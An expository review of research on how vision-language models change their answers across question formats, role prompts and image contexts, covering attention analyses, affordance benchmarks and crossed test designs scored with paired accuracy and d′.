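A user can ask about a chair in a photograph with an open question ("What is the material of the chair?"), a yes-or-no question ("Is the chair made of leather?"), or a choice of leather, fabric, wood and plastic. All three depend on the same visual fact, so a model that answers "leather" to the first should answer "yes" to the second and choose leather in the third. If it doesn't, its reading of the image has changed when it shouldn't have. It can be useful for a question to alter a model's visual tokens, for instance by marking the relevant object, but a different answer format doesn't justify a different reading.

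The formats still differ in ways that affect scores. A yes/no question has to mention a possible answer, and Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) point out in *FramingQA* that this leaves no neutral way to ask it. Guessing also gets half of yes/no questions right, a quarter of four-option questions, and hardly any open ones.

### Losing a correct answer

In *Tinted Frames* (March 2026), Fan, Luo and colleagues measured how often a model that answers an open question correctly gets it wrong in another format. They gave several small open VLMs open questions from two benchmarks, GQA and SeedBench, and kept the ones each model got right. They then used GPT-5.1 to rewrite these as yes/no and multiple-choice questions, except that SeedBench already had multiple-choice options. The *cross-framing inconsistency* rate is the share of the kept questions that the model got wrong in at least one of the other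 two formats.

The rate exceeded 15% on GQA for Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it reached 26% on GQA and 38% on SeedBench, and was highest for tasks that involve locating several objects, such as counting and judging spatial relations.

Some of these failures come from badly converted questions. When people checked 100 examples of each kind of conversion, they accepted 96.5% of the open questions recast as yes/no and 94.8% of those recast as multiple choice. If no question was converted badly both ways, almost 9% of the GQA items had a bad version. Not every bad version produces a wrong answer, but bad versions could account for a good part of a failure rate just above 15%.

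Scoring methods can add to the apparent effect of a question's form. Fan and colleagues scored GQA by matching strings, which can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. In an extreme case from *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 35.9% to 1.9% when the option labels, set in double brackets, changed from capital to lower-case letters, because fewer than 5% of its responses then contained a usable choice. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent sensitivity of text models to rigid scoring of this kind.

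### How much disagreement to expect anyway

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in every format, and its success in one format is independent of its success in the others. Of the questions it answers correctly in open form, it will get 20% wrong when they are asked as yes/no questions. If they are also asked in a third format, it will get 36% wrong in at least one of the two new formats (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), even though its average accuracy is the same in all three.

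Real failures overlap more than this, because some questions are easy in any format. Suppose a model always gets 60% of the questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, whatever the format. Out of 100 questions, it answers 80 correctly in open form, 60 easy and 20 hard. It will then get at least one new version wrong for about 15 of those 20 hard questions. Its inconsistency rate is 19% (15 of 80), above the 15% threshold, even though format has no effect on its accuracy.

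This also makes the differences between tasks hard to interpret. If a model is weak at counting, more of the counting questions will be these even-chance ones, and counting will show more inconsistency even if the format has no effect.

Rewording a question without changing its format is one way to find the expected level of disagreement. In *CrossPanel* (2026), a test of scientific figures, Qwen3.5-35B scored between 66.8% and 67.6% with four orders of the same options, but it changed its answer on 82 of the 247 questions (33%). In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions in 47% of pairs of opposite yes/no questions. For example, it answered "no" when asked whether two things were the same and "no" when asked whether they were different.

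Some newer models are steadier. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) compared two wordings of a question about eye charts in July 2026. Claude's most common answer was the same under both wordings for every chart. Grok's matched on 42% of charts in its fast mode but on all of them in its thinking mode, while Gemini's agreement fell from 75% to 50% when it switched to thinking. (These percentages fit a set of only 12 charts.)

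The other necessary comparison is the *reverse rate*, the share of correct closed answers that fail in open form. Fan and colleagues started from correct open answers, so their rate counts losses but not gains. If b questions are right only in open form and c only in closed form, out of n in total, then

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n.

A large b can therefore accompany no loss of accuracy, or even an improvement.

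*Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) provides a complete example, though with text questions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 981 questions with five options and again with ten:

| | Right with ten options | Wrong with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Right with five options | 804 | 115 |
| Wrong with five options | 11 | 51 |

Of the questions the model answered correctly with five options, it got 12.5% wrong when given ten. Only 1.3% of its correct ten-option answers became wrong with five. Random switching would have produced similar percentages in both directions, so the extra options lowered its score.

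With ten options, the model scored 88.0% on ordinary questions but 62.6% on negative ones, such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" This gap doesn't prove that the model was at fault, because adding an option such as "lizard" to that question would create a second correct answer.

### Frontier models with and without options

Recent tests of frontier models mostly find higher scores with options. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash questions from six video benchmarks. Two language models judged its open answers, and a further check matched each open answer to the closest option. These are the scores on three of the benchmarks:

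| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open, judged by Claude | Open, judged by GPT | Open, matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |

On EgoSchema, the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores is at least 50 points when the open answers are judged strictly, but less than seven when the same answers are matched to the closest option. The matching may be too generous, since a vague answer can still be closest to the right option. But the strict judging clearly exaggerates how much the model's reading changed.

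Piercy and colleagues also tested agents that search a video over several steps, hiding the answer options until the search was finished. One agent, Gaia, scored 85.5% on NExT-QA whether it saw the options at the start or only at the end. On LVBench, it scored 82.3% when it saw them at the start and 79.2% when it saw them only at the end. For this agent, the options seem to have helped more with choosing an answer than with finding evidence.

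*OVO-S-Bench* (2026) tests spatial understanding of video. On a sample of 200 questions, GPT-5.4 got 90 right in open form and 111 right when given answer options. Of the 89 it got wrong with options, 37% (about 33) had a partly or fully correct open answer. So at most 33 questions went from right to wrong when options were added, and 21 more questions went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. An inconsistency rate calculated only over the questions answered correctly in open form would count the losses but miss the larger number of gains.

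Offering fewer answer options can raise accuracy just by making a lucky guess more likely. In *HumanVQA* (2026), reducing the original options to two raised GPT-6-Luna's accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% and Gemini-3.8-Flash's from 79.2% to 89.4%. People's accuracy also rose, from 57.8% to 73.6% in the viewing condition where they did best.

### Where the model looks

Inconsistency rates can't show why an answer changed, so Fan and colleagues also examined the models' attention. They prepared three formats of each question, using 10,000 questions from GQA and about 300 from V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs. Both sets have boxes marking the relevant part of each image.

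The image came before the question, so the question's format can affect only how later tokens use the visual tokens. Some visual information reaches the answer indirectly, for instance from an image patch through a word in the question. *Attention rollout* estimates the total visual information that travels along all such paths.

It starts with W, the table of attention weights in one layer, averaged over the attention heads. Each layer also carries a token's existing features forward, so rollout gives half the weight to the token itself:

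A = ½W + ½I,

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying these tables from the first layer to the last gives each input token's estimated share in the output. Fan and colleagues add a correction for early tokens, which more of the later tokens can attend to.

Take a network with two layers. In the first, a question word gives 40% of its attention to the patch showing the chair, which rollout halves to 0.2. In the second, the answer token gives 50% of its attention to that word and 10% directly to the patch, which become 0.25 and 0.05. If the patch attended only to itself in the first layer, its total share is

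0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.10.

Half of it arrives through the question word, which a map of the last layer alone would miss.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the marked region received 19% of the attention for open GQA questions, about 12% for yes/no questions and about 13% for multiple choice. On V\*, the closed formats roughly halved the region's share. More attention went to "sink" tokens, which are uninformative parts of the image that tend to attract a lot of attention.

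The early layers behaved alike in all three formats. Differences appeared in roughly layers 12 to 22, where earlier research had found that these models combine visual and textual information. Changing the question itself affected attention about three times as much as changing an added instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No". The results for other models were similar, except that Gemma 3's attention to the image as a whole sometimes rose for yes/no questions, though its attention to the marked region still fell.

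This shift is much harder to dismiss as random switching than the wrong answers are, but it could be harmless. A model has to name the material to answer "leather" but only confirm it to answer "yes". With multiple choice, it also has to read the options, which leaves less attention for the image.

### Putting the attention back

Fan and colleagues recognized that lower attention might be efficient, so they tested whether restoring it would improve the answers. For each closed question, they compared the model's attention with its attention on the open version and used the ratio as a multiplier. One intervention increased attention to the whole image, and the other increased attention to the marked region while keeping total attention to the image constant.

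| Intervention | V\*, yes/no | V\*, multiple choice | GQA, both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the whole image | +2.7 points | +1.6 points | about +0.2 points |
| More attention to the marked region | +2.0 points | +2.9 points | about +1.3 points |

Attention evidently affects the answers, and accuracy on V\* rose steadily as the researchers increased the multiplier. But the second intervention uses the correct location, which would be a useful hint in any format. To show that it corrects a problem caused by closed questions, the researchers would need to give open questions a similar boost and find a smaller benefit. They describe misplaced attention as the principal cause of the errors, but gains of one to three points are better evidence that it is a contributing cause than that it is the main one.

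They also developed a remedy that doesn't need the boxes when the model is in use. It inserts eight learned tokens between a closed question and its instruction. These tokens are lists of numbers that don't correspond to words, and training adjusts them but not the model. Training rewards correct answers and penalizes attention that differs from the model's attention for the open version of the question. Examples count for more when the model is already confident in the correct answer, because its attention is then more likely to be worth copying.

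The tokens reduced inconsistency on GQA across the tested models in general. Of 35 scores, from five models on seven benchmarks, 27 rose, five fell and three stayed the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 67.0% to 69.5% on V\* and from 63.7% to 66.4% on RealWorldQA, but fell from 71.5% to 68.8% on HallusionBench. (The V\* scores fit a test of 233 questions, so that gain is six questions.)

Qwen's average on four benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 64.0%. Without the attention penalty, it reached only 62.6%, which suggests that copying the open pattern matters. But with 12 tokens instead of eight, the average was 62.9%, so much of this small gain depends on the number of tokens.

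### Does attention show what a model uses?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a model's attention explains its answer. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) argues that attention shows where signals go but not whether they determined the answer. It cites work on language models in which researchers changed a model's attention without changing its predictions.

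*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the popular idea that sharply focused attention indicates a correct answer. In three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between focus and correctness was almost zero. Yet masking the most attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) found a much larger effect on V\* and included random masking as a necessary control. Masking the regions its model attended to lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

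These results are compatible because a model may need the region it attends to and still misjudge what is there. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where the model attends to the right region but its text gives the wrong attribute.

Another weakness of rollout is that it combines attention weights without measuring their effect on the answer. According to *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), weighting attention by gradients gives more faithful maps. A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if an attention weight changed slightly, so the method emphasizes the connections that matter for that answer.

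Blanking out the marked region in every question format would test Fan and colleagues' explanation more directly. If closed questions make the model rely less on the region, blanking it should change fewer answers to closed questions, after allowing for the greater chance of a lucky guess.

### Prompts that favour the text or the image

In *Which Source Wins?* (August 2026), Ghosh, Gupta and Wang studied how VLMs choose between conflicting sources. They gave each model the text of one arithmetic problem and an image of a different one. The original prompt presented the text as the problem and the image as an attachment, while a neutral prompt called them "Source A" and "Source B".

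The researchers measured how strongly a model favoured the text's answer over the image's, using the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. They then made one source harder to read and recorded how far the preference moved towards the other. The asymmetry is

A = (shift when the text is damaged) − (shift when the image is damaged).

A was positive under both prompts in all five open models tested, so damaging the text had the larger effect. The neutral prompt reduced A from 0.81 to 0.06 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but raised it from 1.60 to 1.95 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In Phi-3.5-Vision, the neutral prompt made no detectable difference.

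The wording therefore affects how these models use the two sources, but this isn't clearly unwanted, since calling the text "the problem" is a reason to answer that problem. The type of evidence had a more consistent influence than the prompt. When a chart and a written report gave conflicting answers to one question, A became negative in all six models tested.

Ghosh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash only with neutral prompts, so their results don't show how framing affects frontier models. The results are still a useful baseline, but they vary between runs. In two runs on the same undamaged arithmetic problems, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the text in 65.9% and 60.2% of its usable answers, so a five-point change under a new prompt might only reflect this variation.

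### Photographs that change the description of a breed

Changing the photograph can also cause an unwanted change in the answer, even when the question stays the same. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, asked seven VLMs in September 2026 for the typical attributes of "this cat breed", "this dog breed" or "this food category". Some photographs focused on the animal or dish, while others showed it in a wider scene. The researchers used only photographs in which every model had recognized the breed or food. The typical attributes of a breed or food don't depend on what else is in the photograph, so the answers should not change with the scene.

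They compared how often each descriptive term appeared for the two types of photograph, using

TVD = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|,

where P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of term w in the two sets of answers. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no terms in common. The difference was statistically significant in 87 of 210 comparisons for breeds (41%) and 40 of 56 for foods (71%), compared with about 5% expected by chance. The higher figure for foods may partly reflect the larger sample, since each food had 30 photographs of each type and each breed only eight.

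Close-ups generally led the models to use more physical terms for animals and more sensory terms for food. But when Wang and colleagues compared individual photographs, the descriptions didn't consistently differ more between types of photograph than within a type. The models' general descriptions clearly depend on the photograph, but composition explains only part of this.

As a control, the researchers asked two of the models to describe "this image" instead of the breed, which makes the surroundings relevant. With this prompt, the differences were generally larger, and they were significant for 29 of 30 breeds in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and all 30 in GPT-4o-mini. So these models partly distinguish questions about a breed from questions about an image. Wang and colleagues suggest asking the model to name the breed, then asking about that breed without the image. This would keep the shoes out of the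 description, but if the model got the breed wrong, it would describe the wrong animal.

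## Reports of the same scene under different roles and purposes

When a prompt gives a VLM a role, some change in its description of a scene is correct, but it is hard to say how much. A wheelchair user asking about a room needs to know about the step at the door, while a chef may care more about the stove. Other answers should stay the same across contexts, such as a cat's breed when the cat is photographed in different rooms.

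### What a scene offers, and to whom

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea of an affordance, which covers harms as well as uses. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, even if nobody wants to sit down. But knee height depends on the animal, so a surface an adult can sit on may be too high for a toddler. In 1984, William Warren found that both tall and short adults judged a step climbable up to about 0.88 times their own leg length.

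Gibson's followers disagree about what kind of thing an affordance is. Some regard it as a property of the object, like the solubility of sugar, which sugar has even when dry. In 2003 the philosopher Anthony Chemero argued that it is a relation between an animal's abilities and a feature of its surroundings. On that account, "climbable" is like "taller than", which describes one thing only in relation to another. Both sides agree that affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them.

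Role prompts differ in what they change about the agent. The role of a wheelchair user changes the agent's abilities, so a staircase is no longer a way to the upper floor. The role of a chef mostly changes the agent's interests. A chef can still sit on a sofa but may have no reason to mention it. A model that ignores the wheelchair user role may therefore say something false, while ignoring the chef role may only make its report unhelpful.

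### Categories made for a purpose

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied *ad hoc categories*, which people make up to serve a goal. "Things to save from a fire" might include children, pets, jewellery and photograph albums, which have little else in common. In an experiment published in 1983, people read lists of items and tried to name the category. Ad hoc categories were much easier to name after a short story about a relevant situation, which gave people a purpose that connected the items. The story made little difference for ordinary categories such as furniture.

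People can also fail to see that an object could serve their purpose. Karl Duncker called this *functional fixedness*, and demonstrated it by asking people to mount candles on a door. The solution was to tack small boxes to the door as platforms. All seven participants given empty boxes solved the problem, but only three of the seven given boxes holding candles, matches and tacks did. The groups were tiny, but Robert Adamson found a similar gap with larger groups in 1952.

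People missed this change even though they could all see the boxes. The boxes' use as containers evidently made their use as platforms harder to think of. A VLM that doesn't mention a use may likewise have encoded everything it needed.

### The claim that 90% of a description depends on context

*Semantic-First Spatial Cognition* (Farzulla, January 2026) reported that changing the role given to a VLM changed nearly everything it said about a scene. The open model Qwen-VL 30B described objects and their uses in 479 everyday photographs under seven roles: a neutral observer, a chef, a security professional, a four-year-old child, a wheelchair user, a person in an emergency and a person at leisure.

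Farzulla compared the reports using *Jaccard similarity*,

J(A, B) = (number of words in both reports) / (number of words in either report),

counting each different word once. The average over 9,244 pairs of reports was 0.095. Farzulla subtracted this from 1 and concluded that more than 90% of the description depended on context. The paper also proposed that such models work out what objects are for before they work out the geometry of the scene.

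Jaccard similarity is a strict measure of overlap. Two reports that each use 40 distinct words and have half of them in common score only 20/60, or 0.33. The measure also misses synonyms and can make opposites look alike: "hold the door open" and "hold the door shut" score 0.6. The program treated "surface" and "surface," as different words because of the comma.

A version from July 2026, *Context-Dependent Affordance Computation in Vision-Language Models*, repeated the claim and added a measure of how similar the reports were in meaning. The measure compared lists of numbers that a language model had computed for each report, and the average similarity was 0.415. Farzulla again subtracted the score from 1 and said that 58.5% of the meaning depended on context. But a similarity of 0.415 doesn't mean that two reports share 41.5% of their meaning, any more than a correlation of 0.4 means that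 two measurements agree 40% of the time.

### Reports with nothing in them

The September 2026 revision describes a more basic problem. The earlier paper said it had excluded reports listing no objects, but the program had kept them. Of the 3,213 Qwen reports the program could parse, 363 were empty, including 307 from the chef prompt.

An empty list was often a reasonable answer, because the photographs included zebras, surfers and ski slopes, which have little relevance to a chef. The program still scored every comparison that involved an empty report as zero.

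About 11% of the reports were empty. A comparison uses two reports, so it has two chances of including an empty one, and 22% of the comparisons did. If the other 78% had an average similarity of 0.121, the overall average is

0.78 × 0.121 + 0.22 × 0 ≈ 0.094,

which matches the published 0.095 apart from rounding.

The January paper listed 477 objects for the chef and between 1,181 and 1,533 for each of the other roles. Farzulla took the chef's lower count as a sign that the role filtered the scene for kitchen equipment.

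The empty reports also cast doubt on a second finding. Farzulla had reduced a large table of numbers to a few underlying factors, one of which separated the chef from the other six roles. The July version called this factor a "Culinary Manifold". The analysis used 360 photographs with a parsed report for every role. But 307 chef reports were empty, so at most 172 of the 479 photographs had a chef report with any text, and at least 188 of the 360 must have had an empty one. The factor may largely have separated empty reports from those with text.

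The corrected average of 0.121 is still very low, so the correction alone doesn't refute the original claim. The larger problem is that nobody knew what score to expect when the role stayed the same. Qwen's word choice was partly random, and the original prompts changed the question as well as the role. For example, the emergency prompt asked about tools for immediate survival. Farzulla withdrew the percentages, the culinary label and the proposed order of processing. Comparing answers could not have established that order.

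The revision also dropped a comparison with people. The January paper had searched human descriptions of photographs for words such as "sit", "eat" and "walk", then noted that the selected descriptions were about what people could do, a result the search had guaranteed.

### Changing the role or only the wording

For the revision, Farzulla ran a new experiment in which the task stayed the same across roles. Each prompt asked for exactly three clearly visible objects and one physically plausible use for each. The roles were a neutral observer, a chef, a security professional and a wheelchair user. If nothing in the picture suited the role, the model was to give an ordinary use, so it could still answer as a chef when shown a ski slope.

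Each role had two wordings. For example, one began "You are a wheelchair user", and the other asked the model to take a wheelchair user's perspective. Farzulla ran every prompt with two random seeds, which control chance variation in a model's choice of words. With 48 images, this made 48 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 768 requests for each of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and a version of LLaVA listed as llava:13b.

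The role effect minus the wording effect measures how much more the reports differed between roles than between two phrasings of the same role. For Qwen the difference was 0.0146, which suggests that role mattered more than phrasing, but the interval (−0.0003 to 0.0295) just includes zero. For LLaVA it was −0.0266, so rephrasing the request changed the words of the reports more than changing the role did.

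These results remove the evidence for a massive role effect, but they don't show that roles have no effect. The measure still counts words, so changing a table's use from "eating" to "barrier" barely affects the score. Telling the models not to invent objects for the role, and to fall back on ordinary uses, probably also made the reports more alike. Those instructions were a sensible way to keep the task constant, but with them the experiment can't show how much a role changes the answer when a user assigns it without such limits.

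The LLaVA result suggests that a model's answers may change when they shouldn't, though it has the same limitation. Two phrasings of one request should produce the same uses, but the model could describe those uses in different words.

The comparison also excluded images with unusable answers. Qwen gave 11 unusable answers and LLaVA gave 24, so this excluded at most 11 of the 48 images for Qwen and 24 for LLaVA. Eight of Qwen's 11 were empty lists, four in the chef role and four in the wheelchair user role. If those roles led the model to return empty lists, dropping the images would hide an effect of the role. Scoring the empty lists as zero overlap would repeat the earlier mistake. Farzulla therefore reports how often the models gave usable answers separately from what those answers contained.

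### Questions with a correct answer

Word overlap can't show whether a use is right for the person in the role. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions with answers. Of these, 1,282 ask what an object's own properties allow. The other 718 cover misleading appearances and uses that depend on time, culture or the individual. For example, concrete is safe to walk on only after it sets, and a pushchair can seat an infant but not an adult.

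Most questions had several correct options, and neither people nor models knew how many. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no others. Wang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Type of question | Random guess | Best model | People (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's own properties | 1.8% | 14.9% | 81.9–86.0% |
| Misleading appearance | 44.9% | 69.5% | 84.0–87.2% |
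| Change over time | 1.4% | 13.3% | 81.4–83.7% |
| Culture | 0.9% | 24.6% | 78.8–84.8% |
| Individual | 0.05% | 12.3% | 76.0–81.7% |

The gaps are enormous, but they come partly from how the researchers built the test. They revised each question until a model got it wrong, which lowers models' scores without doing the same to people's. A model also loses points for naming only the best option. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which had the highest overall score at 18%, picked 39% of the correct options, compared with 58% for random guessing. Yet 68% of Gemini's picks were correct, compared with 55% for guessing. It seems to have chosen too few options, so its overall score partly reflects the answer format.

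The individual questions are the closest to a change of role, and most models did worse on them than on questions about an object's own properties. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 14.8% on the property questions and 4.4% on the individual ones. But guessing was much less likely to succeed on the individual questions, so they may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the individual. A4Bench could test more directly whether models miss such changes by asking about the same pushchair twice, once for an infant and once for an adult.

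### Comparing models with what people say

In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) instead used human descriptions as the standard. They gave 18 VLMs and 2,043 people 15 tasks about 40 unpublished photographs. About ten people described each photograph for each task. Three tasks concerned affordances: listing what someone might do in the scene, telling a blind person how to walk through it, and saying where one could sit.

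The researchers converted each description into a list of numbers and measured the distance between people's descriptions and the models'. They then put that distance on a human scale:

HCD = (d − L) / (U − L).

Here d is the distance between a model's descriptions and people's, L is the typical distance between people's descriptions of the same picture, and U is a large distance between human descriptions of different pictures. A score of 0 means the model's descriptions are as close to people's as people's are to one another. A score of 1 means the model's description is about as far off as a human description of another picture.

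Models scored about 0.18 higher on affordances than on the other kinds of task. Better prompts made their answers about emotions, sensations and future events more like people's, but didn't detectably improve their answers about affordances. The models wrote about four times as many words as people did, but this can't easily explain their higher affordance scores, because their affordance answers weren't unusually long.

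Rosenberg and colleagues also found no significant improvement in newer models, the latest from 2025. However, the estimated trend was towards improvement and its interval only just included zero, so the result doesn't show that progress has stopped.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether poor vision was to blame by replacing the photographs with written descriptions that gave distances and positions. Six of the newer models scored 0.22 on the walking and sitting tasks with the descriptions, compared with 0.16 with the photographs. People who read the same descriptions scored 0.11. The researchers conclude that the vision encoder isn't the cause, since the models did no better when the text supplied the layout. The result suggests a problem beyond the encoder, but it can't completely rule out the encoder because the descriptions left out details that the photographs contained.

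The models did slightly better, mainly with sitting, when told they were standing at the camera's position. The researchers suspect that models lack a sense of being a body in the scene, partly because photo captions rarely describe what "you" could do there.

However, this measure scores how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not whether they are correct. If a model suggested a safe low wall as a seat and most people mentioned the bench, the model would score worse even though its answer was good. A fluently described route through a closed door might score quite well, and someone would have to walk the route to discover the error.

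### Trying out the use

A robot can try out the use that a model proposes. SayCan, a 2022 system, scores each available action by multiplying two estimates. The first, from a language model, is how likely the action is to help, and the second is how likely the robot is to be able to carry it out. With invented numbers, picking up a sponge might score 0.6 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for feasibility because the sponge is out of reach, giving 0.06. Moving to the counter might score 0.3 and 0.9, giving 0.27, so the robot moves first. This is close to Chemero's account because the feasibility estimate depends on both the robot and its surroundings.

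Affordances, the actions an object allows, are harder to infer for robots with bodies unlike ours. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez study whether VLMs can do this. To a small flying robot, for example, a chair might be a landing place or an obstacle.

Robots can also show whether a stated purpose changes what a system does in a scene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. One of them, π0.5, did two sets of tasks with and without instructions, with 500 attempts in each condition:

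| Tasks | With instruction | Without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The scene suggests the task | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| The scene leaves the task unclear | 92.6% | 5.8% |

The instruction mattered most in scenes where several tasks were possible, but removing it also lowered π0.5's performance by nearly 60 points in the clearer scenes. The study's heading, that language becomes necessary only in ambiguous scenes, therefore overstates the result.

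Success here means completing the task, so a change of wording can't be mistaken for a change of use. But the tasks involve familiar actions, and a robot can do them without discovering an unfamiliar use for an object. A robot version of Duncker's problem would test whether a robot can make such a discovery, by giving it the same boxes, sometimes empty and sometimes full of tacks, and checking whether the candles ended up on the door.

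## Designing a test that separates right changes from wrong ones

When a new role or question changes a model's answer, the researcher has to know whether the answer should have changed. The safest approach is to decide before the test which changes of context should affect the answer, and then to show the model every image in every context, which is called a *crossed* design.

### One drawing in several contexts

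The crossing lines make a good example. A model sees six drawings that obey a rule, six that break it, and a new drawing to sort. In both kinds of puzzle the rule is "six lines", but in one kind lines continue through a crossing, while in the other a crossing splits them. Two new drawings are enough to start with:

| New drawing | Lines continue | Crossings split lines |
|---|---|---|
| Four lines, one crossing | No (four) | Yes (six) |
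| Six lines, one crossing | Yes (six) | No (eight) |

Every row and every column has one "yes" and one "no", so neither the drawing nor the puzzle gives away the answer by itself. (The comparison drawings need crossings too, because six lines that never touch obey both versions of the rule.)

The table covers only changes that should happen. To test whether a model also changes its answer when it shouldn't, the researcher makes a second version of each puzzle that keeps the rule and the new drawing but uses twelve different comparison drawings. All twelve must be different because switching between the two rules also replaces all twelve. If the irrelevant change were only a reworded question, a model that changed its answer whenever the prompt looked very different would appear to distinguish relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

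Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built text questions with a similar design. They paired a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier each with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one, and asked whether using the machine was wise. All four questions require the same knowledge about the machines, so a model has to consider the state of the room.

A surrounding scene is harder to vary independently, because changing it changes the image. The researcher can keep the object's pixels fixed while editing the scene, then compare the effect with that of a same-sized edit that shouldn't matter. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) ran a similar test on odd pictures, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. In ten of eleven open models, turning the odd object grey weakened the preference for the correct answer more than turning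 the rest of the picture grey. Greying an equal area elsewhere made almost no difference.

### Scoring answers in pairs

In a crossed test, a drawing's two appearances under different rules form a pair that requires opposite answers. The pair scores a point only if both answers are right. Some simple models show why this is stricter than counting single answers:

| Model | Single answers right | Pairs right | Groups of four right |
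|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Right 70% of the time, independently | 70% | 49% | 24% |

The 49% is 0.7 × 0.7, the expected share of pairs with both answers right if the two answers are independent. If they aren't, a model that gets 70% of single answers right could get anywhere from 40% to 70% of the pairs right.

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies this scoring to ordinary photographs. Each group has two similar photographs and two questions, and the correct answers alternate. To find the photographs, the researchers looked for pairs whose captions CLIP or a similar model had mixed up. ChatGPT then wrote questions that should have different answers for the two pictures. These are some of the results, including models added in 2025:

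| | Single answers | One question, both photographs | One photograph, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 12.7% |

If errors were independent, o3 would get 55% of groups right given its 86.1% accuracy, which is almost exactly its score. LLaVA-1.5 would get about 21%, but it got only 12.7%. A model loses groups this way if it tends to give the same answer for both photographs, because one of the two answers must then be wrong.

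All four models are now old. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* tested newer open models with the image before the question, and InternVL3-8B got 35.5% of NaturalBench groups right and Qwen3-VL-8B 35.1%. In the same study, LLaVA-1.5 always answered "Yes" when the question came first. It scored 50% on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in the picture, and got 0% of the NaturalBench groups right.

NaturalBench also adjusts the threshold between each model's two answers so that the model gives each answer twice per group. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The adjustment uses information about the answers that a model wouldn't normally have, and it raises the chance of getting a group right by guessing to one in six. Still, the gain suggests GPT-4o often ranked the pictures correctly but gave the answer it was biased towards.

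NaturalBench's scoring is useful for a test of context, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model changes its reading of an image. Its two questions about a photograph are about different facts, and a model could answer both from one interpretation.

### Two rates of change

Pairs that require opposite answers can't reveal unwanted changes. For those, the test needs the pairs in which the answer should stay the same, and two rates:

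required changes made = pairs that changed and should have / all pairs that should change

unwanted changes = pairs that changed and shouldn't have / all pairs that should stay the same

Suppose a model changes its answer in 60 of 100 pairs that require a change and in 25 of 100 that don't. The signal-detection measure d′, which compares hits with false alarms, can combine the two:

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.25) ≈ 0.25 + 0.67 ≈ 0.93.

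So the model is fairly weak at distinguishing the two kinds of context change. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.29, and 100 pairs of each kind may be too few to rank similar models.

Either rate alone can make a poor model look excellent, as these invented cases show:

| Model | Required changes made | Unwanted changes | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 60% | 25% | 0.93 |
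| Changes almost every time | 95% | 90% | 0.36 |
| Hardly ever changes | 10% | 1% | 1.04 |

The second model makes the most required changes, but it changes nearly as often when it shouldn't. The third has the fewest unwanted changes, and even the highest d′, although it misses nine out of ten changes it should make. That is why a report should always give both rates alongside d′. Another number, the *criterion*, measures the general reluctance to change:

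c = −½ [z(required changes made) + z(unwanted changes)].

It is 0.21 for the first model, −1.46 for the second and 1.80 for the third, where a positive number means reluctance.

Real models differ in this way too. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five VLMs whether a street photograph came from within 150 metres of a claimed place. Some models said yes much more readily than others. No model reached a d′ of 1, and ranking the models by accuracy reversed their ranking by d′.

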